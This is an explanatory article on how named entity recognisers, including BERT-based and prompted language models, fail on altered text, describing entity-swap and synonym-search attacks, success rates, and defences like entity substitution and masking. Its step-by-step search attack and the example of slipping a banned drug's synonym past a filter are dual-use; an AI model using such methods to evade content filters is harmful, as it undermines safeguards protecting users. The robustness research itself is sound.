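# Testing and Defending Named Entity Recognition Against Altered Text: Entity Substitution and Random Masking

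## How entity recognisers work and why altered text misleads them

Named entity recognition (NER) finds the names in a text and labels each with a type, such as person, location or organisation. Search engines, translation systems, text summarisers and programs that strip personal details from documents all use it. Researchers compare recognisers on sentences labelled by hand, and for about a decade the best have scored above 90 out of 100 on the standard English news collection. The scores drop, sometimes by a third or more, when someone edits the test sentences in ways that shouldn't change the correct labels, such as replacing one city with another or "bought" with "purchased". Researchers have tried to reduce this drop by editing the training sentences too, either swapping in other names or garbling the existing ones.

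The sentence "Nadia Petrov flew from Bari to work for Reuters" names a person, a location (a port city in southern Italy) and an organisation (a news agency). The other five words belong to no entity and are called context words. Most recognisers assign a tag to each word. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang) describes BIO, now the usual tagging scheme. The first word of an entity gets a tag starting with B (beginning), any further words in the entity get a tag starting with I (inside), and all other words get O (outside).

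| Nadia | Petrov | flew | from | Bari | to | work | for | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O | O | O | B-ORG |

The separate B tag matters when two names of the same type are next to each other. In a headline like "Bari Rome trains cancelled", two B tags mark Bari and Rome as separate places, whereas tagging both words as "inside" would merge them into one.

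### Scoring the output

Suppose a recogniser labels Nadia Petrov and Reuters correctly but labels Bari an organisation. Two of the three entities it output are correct, so its precision is 2/3. It also correctly labelled two of the three entities in the sentence, so its recall is 2/3. Entity-level F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is again 2/3. Researchers usually multiply this by 100 and report 66.7.

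An entity counts as correct only if both its span and its type are right. A wrong type counts as both a false entity and a missing one. Tagging "Petrov" alone as the person would lower the score exactly as much as the mistake about Bari. Missing Bari altogether would lower it less, because precision would rise to 1 while recall stayed at 2/3, giving an F1 of 80.

Some papers score less strictly and count single words. By that measure, the recogniser that mislabels Bari gets three of the four name words right and scores 75. Other papers accept partial overlaps. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports that one model scored 83.6 under relaxed matching and 76.4 under exact matching on the same output. Comparing F1 figures across papers is therefore risky unless they use the same scoring rule.

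Five labelled datasets recur in the research on altered text. *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) attacked recognisers on four of them, and *RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) altered OntoNotes 5.0.

| Dataset | Text | Entity types | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (English part) | Reuters news stories from 1996 | person, location, organisation, miscellaneous | 3,684 |
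| OntoNotes 5.0 | newswire, broadcasts, magazines, phone calls, web text | 18, including countries and cities, buildings, laws and works of art | 8,262 |
| W-NUT 2017 | tweets and online comments | person, location, corporation, product, creative work, group | 1,287 |
| BC5CDR | biomedical text | disease, chemical | 4,796 |
| NCBI-disease | biomedical text | disease | 939 |

### Three kinds of recogniser

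Attack studies have tested token classifiers more than any other kind of recogniser. A token classifier starts from an encoder, a neural network that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers that depends on the token and the rest of the sentence. The best-known encoder, BERT, was pretrained to fill in hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. To get a recogniser, *BERT* (2018) added one layer that maps each token's numbers to a score for every tag, then fine-tuned the whole network by training it further on labelled sentences. When BERT's vocabulary breaks a rare name into pieces, the added layer reads only the first piece. The smaller version scored 92.4 on CoNLL-2003 and the larger 92.8.

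That layer decides each tag separately, which can produce nonsense. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, point out that an I-PER tag cannot follow B-LOC, and that independent decisions have no way to respect such a rule. Their remedy is a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that scores the tag sequence as a whole. For a sentence X and a sequence of tags y, the score is

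$$s(X,y) = \sum_i A_{y_i,\,y_{i+1}} + \sum_i P_{i,\,y_i}$$

where P holds the network's score for each tag at each word and A holds a learned score for each step from one tag to the next. Training raises the probability of the correct sequence against all other possible ones, and at test time a dynamic programme picks out the best.

Suppose the network scores "Nadia" 2.1 for B-LOC and 1.9 for B-PER, and "Petrov" 3.0 for I-PER. Choosing the highest-scoring label for each word gives B-LOC followed by I-PER, which is not a valid entity. If the transition matrix A adds −4 for that step and +1 for the step from B-PER to I-PER, the invalid pair totals 1.1 and the correct pair 5.9. *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF* (2019) puts a CRF layer on top of BERT, and two of the recognisers that Lin and colleagues attacked use this design.

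A CRF protects mostly against broken spans and does not help with the mistake about Bari. A lone B-ORG between two O tags is as valid as a lone B-LOC, so the choice between them depends mainly on the encoder's scores for that word.

A second way to build a recogniser is to fine-tune a generative language model to write the entities out as text. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, did this with eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and compared five output formats. In the best format, the model copies the sentence and brackets the names: `[Nadia Petrov PER] flew from [Bari LOC] to work for [Reuters ORG]`. In the worst, it gives each name's character positions (Bari runs from 23 to 27). The average score on CoNLL-2003 was 93.6 with inline brackets and 61.6 with positions, so a model can score poorly because it miscounts characters, even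 when it recognises the names.

With brackets, the strongest of these models scored 93.9 on CoNLL-2003, slightly above the best encoder-based recogniser in the comparison, and 91.3 on OntoNotes, slightly below it. The two kinds of model differed more in their mistakes than in their scores. Nearly half the errors of an encoder-based recogniser were names it left out, compared with about one in seven for the language model, whose most common error was giving a name the wrong type. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between what the model learned in pretraining and the dataset's labelling rules. For example, the model labelled "Permian cash prices" as "location", but the correct label under those rules is "miscellaneous".

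The remaining option is to prompt a general-purpose language model, without further training, with a description of the entity types and either no worked examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). Zero-shot results are often poor. In *NER-D* (2026), a German benchmark, four models averaged between 43.0 and 50.7. On Japanese clinical notes, all nine language models scored below two fine-tuned BERT recognisers, with the best at 33.7 against 83.6 and 84.1. After fine-tuning, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters passed both. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *DiZiNER*, put the average gap between zero-shot and trained recognisers at 32 points. They cut it to about 21 by having several models label the same texts and another model rewrite the instructions wherever the labels differed.

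Good examples in the prompt can improve a language model's entity recognition. In *IntLawNER*, Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (2026) tested nine language models on references to treaties, resolutions and court cases in international law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.3 with no examples and 87.3 with five, which the researchers had picked by hand to show the hard distinctions. The best fine-tuned encoder, trained on about two thousand labelled sentences, scored 84.9. Claude's lead is small next to the statistical uncertainty, but a well-prompted frontier model is at least level with the encoder on this task. These scores are for clean text, so they don't show how well these approaches cope when the text changes.

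### The name and its context

A recogniser can infer an entity's type from the name itself or from its context. A program that has met "Reuters" many times as an organisation can label it from the name alone, and even an unfamiliar surname ending in "-ov" looks like a person's. In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) give the example "The flight to X leaves in two hours", where X must be a location whatever the name is. "Flew from" likewise shows that Bari is a location. "Work for" is weaker evidence, because one can work for a person, such as Nadia Petrov, or an organisation, such as Reuters.

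When Agarwal and colleagues hid the names in sentences that a context-only recogniser had got wrong, human annotators mostly could not tell the type either. A recogniser therefore can't be expected to score perfectly from context alone, but it is fair to expect it to label any name correctly in a sentence like the one about the flight. In their comparison on CoNLL-2003, scored by single words, BERT reached 92.5 with the full sentence, 80.3 with each word alone and 51.6 with only the context. This was early evidence on whether such models memorise names.

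An entity recogniser can raise its score by relying on names it saw in training, because test sets repeat them. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder ran a baseline that only marked names listed in the training data. It scored 59.6 on the English test, and one of the sixteen competing systems beat it by only about half a point.

*Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari, 2020) reports how many names in a test set also occur in the training set in the same form and with the same type. In CoNLL-2003 the share is 52% overall, 82% for locations and 14% for persons. In OntoNotes it is 67% overall. W-NUT 2017 was designed to have no such overlap.

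A recogniser built on BERT scored 95.7 on CoNLL names repeated from the training data, 88.8 on names that shared a word with a training name, and 82.2 on entirely new ones. The overall score of 90.5 therefore depends on the mix of names in the test set as well as on the recogniser. On a test set of only new names, the same program would score about eight points lower. Its score on new names still shows that it does more than look names up, because the spelling of a new name and the words around it also help.

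### Changing the test and changing the training

Researchers alter test sentences in two ways. An entity swap replaces a name with another of the same type, so that Nadia Petrov flies from Gdynia instead of Bari. A context replacement keeps the names and changes the words around them, for instance to "Nadia Petrov jetted from Bari to toil for Reuters". The correct tags stay the same in both cases, so a recogniser that read the sentence as people do should tag the names the same way. Lin and colleagues applied both changes to OntoNotes, and the score of the best recogniser they tested fell from 92.4 to 58.5.

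Both defences change the training data. Entity substitution adds copies of training sentences with the names replaced by others of the same type. If the example were a training sentence, the recogniser would also train on "Omar Haddad flew from Leeds to work for Siemens", with the tags in the same places. Random masking makes the names unreadable, so the recogniser has to rely more on context during training. Letter scrambling, the version Lin and colleagues used, replaces each letter of a name with a random one and keeps the capitals, giving something like "Xkqoe Wzbfuh flew from Jtmw to work for Pgoylrc". Mask-token masking, the other version, replaces whole tokens with the placeholder that stood for a hidden word in BERT's pretraining, so the input shows that something follows "flew from" but gives none of its letters. The recovered share measures how much of the lost F1 each defence restores.

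### Natural shift and deliberate attack

Names and wording change even without an attacker. Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, describe what they call entity drift, where a text from the 1990s is likely to mention Yeltsin and a later one Putin. They also found that unseen names were more common in social media than in newswire, and that the leading recognisers of the time relied heavily on name forms that appeared in their training data. This natural shift affects any recogniser run on text that is newer than its training data or of a different kind. Newsrooms face it every day because much of the news is about people and places that were not in it a year earlier.

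A deliberate attack is an attempt to make the recogniser fail. Some attacks come from writers who gain when the recogniser misses a name, such as a seller trying to get a banned drug's name past a marketplace filter. Researchers also attack recognisers to stress-test them. In the entity attack of Dirkson and colleagues, a program draws 50 random names of the same type from the dataset for each entity, discards those that change the sentence's meaning too much, and looks for one that produces a wrong label. The attack success rate is the share of entities for which it finds one, so it describes the worst case among the names tried.

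Suppose a recogniser mislabels one new name in twenty, and an attacker tries 50 new names. If the errors are independent, the chance that the recogniser mislabels at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A recogniser accurate enough for a newsroom can therefore still fail under most such attacks.

The altered OntoNotes data of Lin and colleagues falls between the two. The researchers replaced each name with a real one drawn at random from the same fine-grained class in Wikidata, a public database of facts, so that a big city replaces a big city. This resembles natural shift, but they had first removed every candidate name that the tested recognisers labelled correctly without context. The remaining names were harder than a fair sample of new names, so the fall from 92.4 to 58.5 probably overstates what those recognisers would lose on next year's news.

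## Swapping entities for others of the same type

How much an entity swap reduces a recogniser's accuracy depends heavily on how the tester picks the new name. Names picked at random lowered the F1 of three recognisers by 3 to 7 points on English CoNLL-2003. On OntoNotes, names that the tested systems had already got wrong on their own lowered the F1 of six recognisers by 29 to 44 points. A program that could try up to 50 names for each entity made BERT mislabel 97.5% of the CoNLL entities that BERT had previously labelled correctly.

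### Names picked at random

The easiest test to build needs no outside data. Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, shuffled the names of each type across the whole test set, replacing one person's name with another's, for example. They also made a version with Faker, a Python library that generates fake data, replacing only the person and location names. In one CoNLL sentence, a spokesman named Bala Naidoo talks to Reuters. After shuffling, Deborah Compagnoni talks to Watford, and in the Faker version, Jeremy Shukla talks to Reuters.

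Srinivasan and Vajjala swapped entities for others of the same type in three languages, partly on MultiCoNER, a collection of Wikipedia sentences, questions and search queries. They tested recognisers from the toolkits TNER, Stanza and Flair, and versions of multilingual BERT that they had fine-tuned.

| Test set | Recogniser | Original F1 | Shuffled | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, English | TNER | 91 | 87 | 84 |
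| CoNLL-2003, English | Stanza | 92 | 89 | 85 |
| CoNLL-2003, English | Flair | 92 | 89 | 86 |
| MultiCoNER, English | TNER | 81 | 76 | 79 |
| W-NUT 2017 | TNER | 60 | 63 | 64 |
| CoNLL-2003, German | multilingual BERT | 83 | 80 | 81 |
| MultiCoNER, German | multilingual BERT | 70 | 58 | 55 |
| MultiCoNER, Hindi | multilingual BERT | 62 | 55 | 61 |

Shuffling changes only which name appears in which sentence. The names in the test set stay the same, so just as many of them also occur in the training data. The 3 or 4 points lost on English CoNLL therefore measure how much the recognisers relied on a name fitting its surroundings. For example, a sentence in which a spokesman talks to Watford, a football club, would be unusual. Faker brings in names from outside, which lowers scores more on CoNLL, where over 80% of the original locations also occur in the training data.

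On W-NUT 2017 the scores went up. None of its test names appear in the training data, so Faker's names can hardly be less familiar than the originals, and they are probably more ordinary. That doesn't explain why shuffling also raised the score. The test set has only 1,287 sentences, so some of the change may be due to chance. The big losses on German MultiCoNER are also hard to explain. Srinivasan and Vajjala suggest that the German recogniser was weak to begin with, but the Hindi one was weaker and lost only a point with Faker.

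Some of the new errors look odd to a human reader. In a sentence about a player praising his opponent, Stanza recognised the player as a person when he was called Nicol but missed him when he was called Major. In another sentence, about a goal that gave Syria the lead, Stanza labelled Timor-Leste an organisation when it replaced Syria.

### Names from different countries

An average over random names hides large differences between them. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) compiled 20 typical full names for each of the 15 most populous countries, with separate lists for mainland China and Taiwan. The United States also had two lists, one of common names and one of difficult names. The difficult list included Native American and African American names, and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown. They replaced every person's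 name in the CoNLL test set with one name from a list, scored the recogniser on persons, and repeated this for each of the 20 names. The table shows the averages for BERT and for an older network that reads whole words and has no pretrained language model. Scores are calculated per word, so they are higher than entity-level F1 would be.

| Names in the test set | Older network, F1 | BERT, F1 | BERT, recall |
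|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| United States, common | 98.2 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Russia | 98.1 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| India | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Ethiopia | 96.6 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| Nigeria | 94.1 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| United States, difficult | 90.2 | 92.3 | 88.5 |
| Indonesia | 88.7 | 92.0 | 85.8 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 89.8 | 84.2 |

BERT's precision stayed near 98 throughout, so its scores dropped almost entirely because it failed to label some persons as persons. It did better with common American, Russian or Indian names than on the original test set, so swapping names isn't harmful in itself. BERT beat the two older recognisers on most lists, but did worse than at least one of them on Ethiopian, Nigerian and Filipino names.

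F1 varies much more between individual names than between countries. In test sets that differed only in the person name used, the older network scored 98.8 with Jose Mari Andrada, 37.8 with Trinity Washington and 37.9 with My On.

Agarwal and colleagues also replaced persons, locations and organisations together. They sorted the organisations by hand into categories such as airlines, banks, newspapers and sports teams, so that a bank would not be replaced by a newspaper. BERT's score over all types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese names, while the older network's fell from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6, respectively. The older network labelled the newspaper Hari Bhoomi a person even though the word "newspaper" came directly before it.

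### Names that recognisers already get wrong

Lin and colleagues wanted replacements that were real, fitted the sentence and were unfamiliar to the recognisers. Their pipeline for OntoNotes works in steps:

1. A linking program, BLINK, matches each name in the test set to its entry in Wikidata. "Beijing" becomes item Q956.
2. A query looks up what kind of thing the item is an instance of. For Beijing, the answer is "big city".
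3. Another query collects other members of that class, such as Bari.
4. The tested recognisers label each candidate as a sentence of its own, with no other words, and only the names that they get wrong stay in the pool.
5. The program replaces each name in the test set with a random one from the same class in the pool.

Lin and colleagues checked the classes by hand and removed wrong links. For persons, they randomly combined first, middle and last names from Wikidata's lists. In total, they had 279,290 candidates, of which 9,522 were persons' names and the rest belonged to 1,090 classes. The program replaced 93% of the entities in the test set.

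The classes are much narrower than the 18 types in OntoNotes, which puts countries, states and cities under one label. If a replacement only has to match the original's type, a village can replace a country. In experiments by Dirkson and colleagues, "U.S." became "Tavildara", a village in Tajikistan. Later sections discuss how to check whether such a sentence is still a fair test.

The new names overlapped far less with the training data than the old ones did. In the original test set, 68% of the distinct words in names also occurred in names in the training data, compared with 31% after the swap. The share fell from 76% to 17% for countries, cities and states, and from 78% to 8% for nationalities and religious or political groups. It fell less for people's names, from 62% to 32%, because first names recur all over the world.

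The next table gives the F1 scores when only the names changed. BLSTM-CRF is the older kind of network and was trained only on OntoNotes. spaCy and Stanza are software toolkits, and the last three systems are built on pretrained language models.

| Recogniser | Original names | Swapped names | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 52% |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 50% |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 36% |
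| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 35% |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 34% |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 31% |

The six recognisers ranked in the same order before and after the swap, and the stronger ones' scores fell less. Lin and colleagues credit pretraining, which exposes a model to many more names than any labelled dataset does. They also replaced 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the names. Scores fell further with each step, and they fell faster for the weaker recognisers.

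RoBERTa-CRF, the best of the six models, labelled 62.6% of the replaced names exactly right, against 86.4% of the names left unchanged. The largest group of new errors was names with the correct span but the wrong type, at 14.3% against 4.5%. The model missed 10.8% of the replaced names altogether, against 7.1% of the unchanged ones. In 6.5% of cases, against 0.2%, it gave the right type but a span that was off by one word, as one would expect with long, unfamiliar names. The most common new confusion was between natural places, such as mountain ranges and seas, and political ones, such as countries and cities.

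Srinivasan and Vajjala found something similar on English CoNLL when they shuffled names and altered context words together. Strict F1 fell by 9 points, but a score based only on entity spans, not types, fell by 3.

#### How much of the fall comes from the filter

Lin and colleagues conclude that recognisers tend to memorise name patterns instead of reasoning from the context. In one of their examples, a sentence introduces a man as "a host of" a radio station. When the station's name was changed to "Beijing Tiyu Guangbo", the recogniser labelled it a person, although "a host of" rarely comes before a person's name. The example is good, but the overall scores support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to.

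The reason is that step 4 leaves names that are harder to label than a fair sample. If a recogniser labels 70 out of 100 candidate cities correctly without context, the test uses only the other 30.

The filter also helps show whether RoBERTa-CRF uses context. If the recognisers got a name wrong on its own but RoBERTa-CRF got it right in a sentence, the missing information must have come from the sentence. This happened for a good part of the replaced names, so RoBERTa-CRF does use context, often successfully. The exact share is uncertain because over a quarter of the entities are persons, and a random combination of a first name and a surname is probably easy to recognise on its own.

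Lin and colleagues chose the names in this test set because a particular group of recognisers failed on them. If a newer recogniser has different weaknesses, the test doesn't target them, so part of any improvement over the 2021 scores may come from that mismatch.

### Searching for a name that fails

Shuffled names and Wikidata names each produce a fixed altered test set, so every recogniser gets the same sentences. Dirkson and colleagues instead ran a search attack, with up to 50 names for each entity. Their program attacked only entities that BERT had labelled correctly. It discarded names that changed the sentence too much, using a neural network that scores how similar two sentences are, with a minimum score of 0.8. They ran the attack on about 500 sentences from each of four datasets, with three separately trained copies of BERT.

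| Dataset | Attack success rate | Share of successes where BERT missed the name entirely | Implied failure rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 97.5% | 21% | 7.1% |
| W-NUT 2017 | 89.5% | 71% | 4.4% |
| NCBI-disease | 99.2% | 100% | 9.2% |
| BC5CDR | 99.4% | 86% | 9.7% |

BioBERT and SciBERT, two versions of BERT pretrained on scientific text, did no better on the biomedical datasets, with attack success rates above 99% for both.

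The last column is a rough calculation added here for illustration. It assumes that every new name has the same chance p of producing an error and that the tries are independent, and it finds the p that would produce the observed success rate. For CoNLL, setting 1 − (1 − p)^50 to 0.975 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.071$$

So a recogniser that gets 93 out of 100 random swaps right can still be fooled in nearly every search. With the same p, a program would succeed 7% of the time with one try, 52% with ten and 77% with twenty. The success rate depends as much on the number of tries as on the recogniser, so it can't be compared with a fall in F1 on a fixed test set.

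The 7% is a lower limit. Some sentences make the entity's type clear and others hardly hint at it, so p must vary from one entity to the next. If 5% of entities sat in very clear sentences, where a new name fails only 1.4% of the time, and a new name failed 20% of the time for the other 95%, the search would succeed on almost all of the 95% and about half of the rest. That again gives 97.5%, but the average failure rate per swap would be 19%. The similarity check also often leaves fewer than 50 names to try, which implies a higher failure rate per swap. The result therefore rules out a very low rate, but the true figure could be 7% or several times that.

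The attack's success rate in the table is lowest on W-NUT, although recognisers score worst on that dataset. The attack only counts entities that BERT originally got right, and on W-NUT those were probably the easy ones, which would explain the low rate.

On three of the four datasets, the substitute names that caused errors were significantly rarer in the training data than the names they replaced. This fits the idea that BERT struggles with new names. CoNLL was the exception, and Dirkson and colleagues suggest that rare names were no special problem there because BERT's pretraining text closely resembled CoNLL's news text. Some errors on CoNLL came from changes unrelated to rarity, such as turning "New York" into "NEW YORK".

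### Replacing a name with its own synonym

An attacker who wants to hide a particular name can't use any of these swaps. For example, a seller trying to get a banned drug past a filter gains nothing by advertising a different drug. Using another name for the same drug would help, and many drugs have several names.

*On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2020) replaces each chemical and disease in the test sentences of BC5CDR with the closest term found in the Unified Medical Language System, a large vocabulary that links different names for the same thing. On the altered sentences, the F1 of a BERT model pretrained on medical abstracts and hospital notes fell from 89.4 to 74.1 for chemicals and from 82.8 to 34.5 for diseases.

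A synonym often has more words than the original. If the correct tags aren't extended to cover the extra words, the recogniser loses points for right answers. In their follow-up, *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021) adjusted the tags and averaged over ten training runs, but scores still dropped. BioBERT's fell from 86.3 to 36.6 on BC5CDR diseases and from 93.7 to 77.0 on chemicals.

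They give two possible reasons why performance fell more on diseases than on chemicals. One is that chemical synonyms often contain the original word, as when "morphine" becomes "morphine sulfate", whereas the disease "arrhythmia" becomes "heart conduction disorder". The other is that the swap altered more words in the disease data. The second reason can't explain much, because on NCBI-disease, where the swap altered nearly as many words (8.6% against 9.9%), BioBERT's score fell only from 88.7 to 68.3.

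Researchers can also measure this without editing any text. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (Kim and Kang, 2021) uses the concept codes that come with these datasets to sort the test names into three groups. A memorised mention also occurs in the training data. A new synonym is an unseen name for a disease or chemical that occurs there under another name. A new concept is an unseen name for a disease or chemical that doesn't occur there at all. The table gives BioBERT's recall on each group.

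| Dataset | Memorised mentions | New synonyms | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | 95.5 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 97.8 | 82.1 | 87.0 |

Memorised mentions make up 62 to 65% of each test set, so they dominate the overall scores. A list of the disease names in the BC5CDR training data finds 96.7% of the memorised diseases, more than BioBERT does, but none of the others. Ordinary BERT is almost as good as BioBERT on the memorised diseases (91.5) but much worse on new synonyms (64.0), so medical pretraining mostly helps BioBERT handle unseen names.

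BioBERT found 75% of the new disease synonyms that the writers of BC5CDR's abstracts had used, but its F1 was 37 when a program chose the synonyms. Recall and F1 are different measures, and the swapped test also includes names that the program left unchanged, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain much of it. The most likely explanation is that the vocabulary contains many terms that doctors seldom write. The swapped test is therefore probably a better measure of how the model handles a deliberate attack than of how it handles ordinary medical text.

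Recognisers can miss new names even without an attacker. Kim and Kang collected 5,000 sentences that mention COVID-19 and tested BioBERT on them. The model found 45.7% of the mentions after training on NCBI-disease, but only 3.4% after training on BC5CDR diseases. When they changed "COVID-19" to "COVID" in the same sentences, recall rose to 85.8% and 55.1% respectively. The context was identical, so the problem was the form of the name, since few diseases in the training data end in a hyphen and a number.

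Kim and Kang also examined 100 of BioBERT's errors on unseen diseases and attributed 36 to patterns it had learned from single words. For example, "encephalopathy" was always the first word of a name in the training data, so BioBERT left "acute" out of "acute encephalopathy".

### Newer recognisers

These tests all used encoders or older networks as recognisers, and most of the results date from 2020 or 2021. A recogniser built on a current language model could do better or worse.

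The closest study to a replication is *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight models on 17 kinds of edit. One edit moves a sentence to a region that is probably rare in training data, such as Central Asia or Oceania, by changing its names and sometimes its common nouns. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and human annotators checked them. The original sentences came from Few-NERD, a set of labelled Wikipedia sentences. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were fine-tuned on Few-NERD, while the five larger models, including GPT-5, were given only instructions.

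Their measure is the average absolute change in a sentence's F1, so a model scores 25 if a quarter of its sentences go from completely wrong to completely right, or the reverse. Moving the names gave the largest value of the 17 edits, 25.8 on average, and the next largest was 11.8. GPT-5 scored 22.0 and BERT 25.1, which is not a meaningful difference with about 100 sentences per edit.

The newer models were about as sensitive to new names as BERT. But in most cases their performance improved, and they recognized names from distant regions more easily than the originals. Agarwal and colleagues saw the opposite with Vietnamese and Indonesian names. One reason may be that the annotators threw out edited sentences whose labels they were unsure of. Another may be that GPT-4o tends to pick names that are typical of a region and therefore easy to recognize.

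Other recent papers test models on rare or unseen names without swapping names in a standard test set. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that popular language models mistook the rare surname Adomite for a substance, an error similar to those in the older tests. *Padārtha* (2026) compares how well models find classical Sanskrit names that occur in the training data and names that don't. Every model found far more of the names that occur in the training data. The gap was widest for a CRF and for fine-tuned models, while Google's Gemini still found 56 to 67% of the unseen names.

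The same benchmark contains 1,227 names whose correct label in context differs from their usual one, just as "Washington" can be a person in one sentence and a city in another. The fine-tuned models, two of which were language models, mislabeled 27 to 33% of these names, at least as many as they labeled correctly.

Zhan and colleagues took a more favourable view of fine-tuned language models. They replaced the type labels in CoNLL-2003 with symbols, explained what each symbol stood for, and concluded that the models learn to recognise entities and don't just recall which label goes with which name. But they kept the names in the sentences the same, so the experiment doesn't test how the models handle unfamiliar names.

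## Replacing the words around an entity

A recogniser can mislabel a name when only the words around it change. Dirkson and colleagues searched for synonyms that would cause errors, and made BERT mislabel 36.3% of the CoNLL entities it had got right and part of each entity in another 51.0%. F1 usually fell by 4 to 10 points on fixed test sets with up to three words replaced in each sentence. Researchers have used these results on both sides of a dispute over whether recognisers memorise names and neglect the context.

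### Searching for the most damaging synonym

Dirkson and colleagues attack each entity separately, because a recogniser may depend on different words for different names. For one entity, their program works like this:

1. It deletes each context word in turn and measures how far the recogniser's score for the correct label falls. It ranks the words by this measure, leaving out other names and stop words such as "from" and "the".
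2. For the top word, it collects up to 50 synonyms with a similarity above 0.5. The similarity comes from word vectors that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart.
3. It discards synonyms that are a different part of speech, and those that push the similarity between the new sentence and the original below 0.8.
4. If any remaining synonym makes the recogniser mislabel the whole name, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the correct label's score the most, if there is one.
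5. It moves to the next word in the ranking and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the whole name is mislabelled or no words are left.

The 0.5 limit in step 2 is stricter than the one used in earlier attacks on text classifiers. Without it, the 50 nearest neighbours of "bought" would include "forfeited", and those of "cat" would include "dustpan".

The importance of a word w in a sentence X is

$$I_w = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{-w}) & \text{if the label is still correct} \\ F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{-w}) + F_{\bar Y}(X_{-w}) - F_{\bar Y}(X) & \text{if it is now wrong} \end{cases}$$

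where X₋w is the sentence without w, F_Y is the recogniser's raw score for the correct label and F_Ȳ is its score for the wrong label that it now prefers. For a name of several words, the program adds up the importance for each of them.

Suppose the target is Bari in "Nadia Petrov flew from Bari to work for Reuters". The program leaves names and stop words alone, so it can change only "flew" and "work". The recogniser scores Bari 5.0 for B-LOC and 1.0 for B-ORG. Without "work", the B-LOC score drops to 4.6 but is still the highest, so the importance of "work" is 0.4. Without "flew", B-LOC drops to 2.2 and B-ORG rises to 2.9, so the importance of "flew" is (5.0 − 2.2) + (2.9 − 1.0) = 4.7. The program therefore tries synonyms for "flew" first.

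The table gives the results for three kinds of BERT, each averaged over three training runs. A partial success means the recogniser mislabelled at least half of the name but not all of it.

| Dataset | Recogniser | Full success | Partial success | Context words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | BERT | 36.3% | 51.0% | 15.6% |
| W-NUT 2017 | BERT | 42.2% | 51.6% | 13.2% |
| NCBI-disease | BERT | 20.2% | 29.3% | 12.4% |
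| NCBI-disease | BioBERT | 20.9% | 30.1% | 9.1% |
| NCBI-disease | SciBERT | 26.4% | 39.0% | 8.7% |
| BC5CDR | BERT | 38.8% | 45.9% | 12.3% |
| BC5CDR | BioBERT | 37.9% | 44.8% | 9.8% |
| BC5CDR | SciBERT | 45.0% | 53.3% | 8.5% |

In one partial success, changing "bought" to "purchased" in "The Republic of China bought flowers" makes the recogniser tag only "China" as a location. If such cases count as errors, as they do in entity-level F1, the attack succeeded on 87.3% of CoNLL entities and 93.8% of those in W-NUT. But the partial success rates look too high, because most names in CoNLL are a single word, which a recogniser can't get partly wrong. The program may have counted the pieces into which BERT splits rare names instead of whole words. This problem doesn't affect the full success rates.

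SciBERT did worst, even though the program changed fewer words to mislead it. BioBERT started from BERT's vocabulary and weights, while SciBERT learned from scratch on scientific papers with its own vocabulary. Dirkson and colleagues suspect that this makes SciBERT more sensitive to everyday English words near a name.

Replacing one word was enough in over 75% of BERT's cases, and in 65 to 76% of cases for the two scientific models. The replaced words were mostly within one or two words of the name, and many were verbs. Dirkson (2022), whose doctoral thesis *Knowledge discovery from patient forums* includes these experiments, attributes the errors to synonyms that the model rarely saw in training, such as "salubrious" for "healthy". Distant words mattered mainly in lists. In a sentence listing groups of nuns and priests with their numbers and countries of origin, a change more than 20 words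 away could alter a label. Longer sentences and shorter names were easier to attack.

In a separate run on CoNLL, the ranking in step 1 raised the full success rate from 9.5% to 37.3%. The ranking only changes the order in which the program tries words, but the order probably matters because of the similarity limit. Each replacement moves the sentence further from the original, so a program that starts with unimportant words can reach the limit before it gets to the important one. Consistent with this, the attacks that succeeded without the ranking changed only half as many words as those that succeeded with it.

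### A toolkit for search attacks

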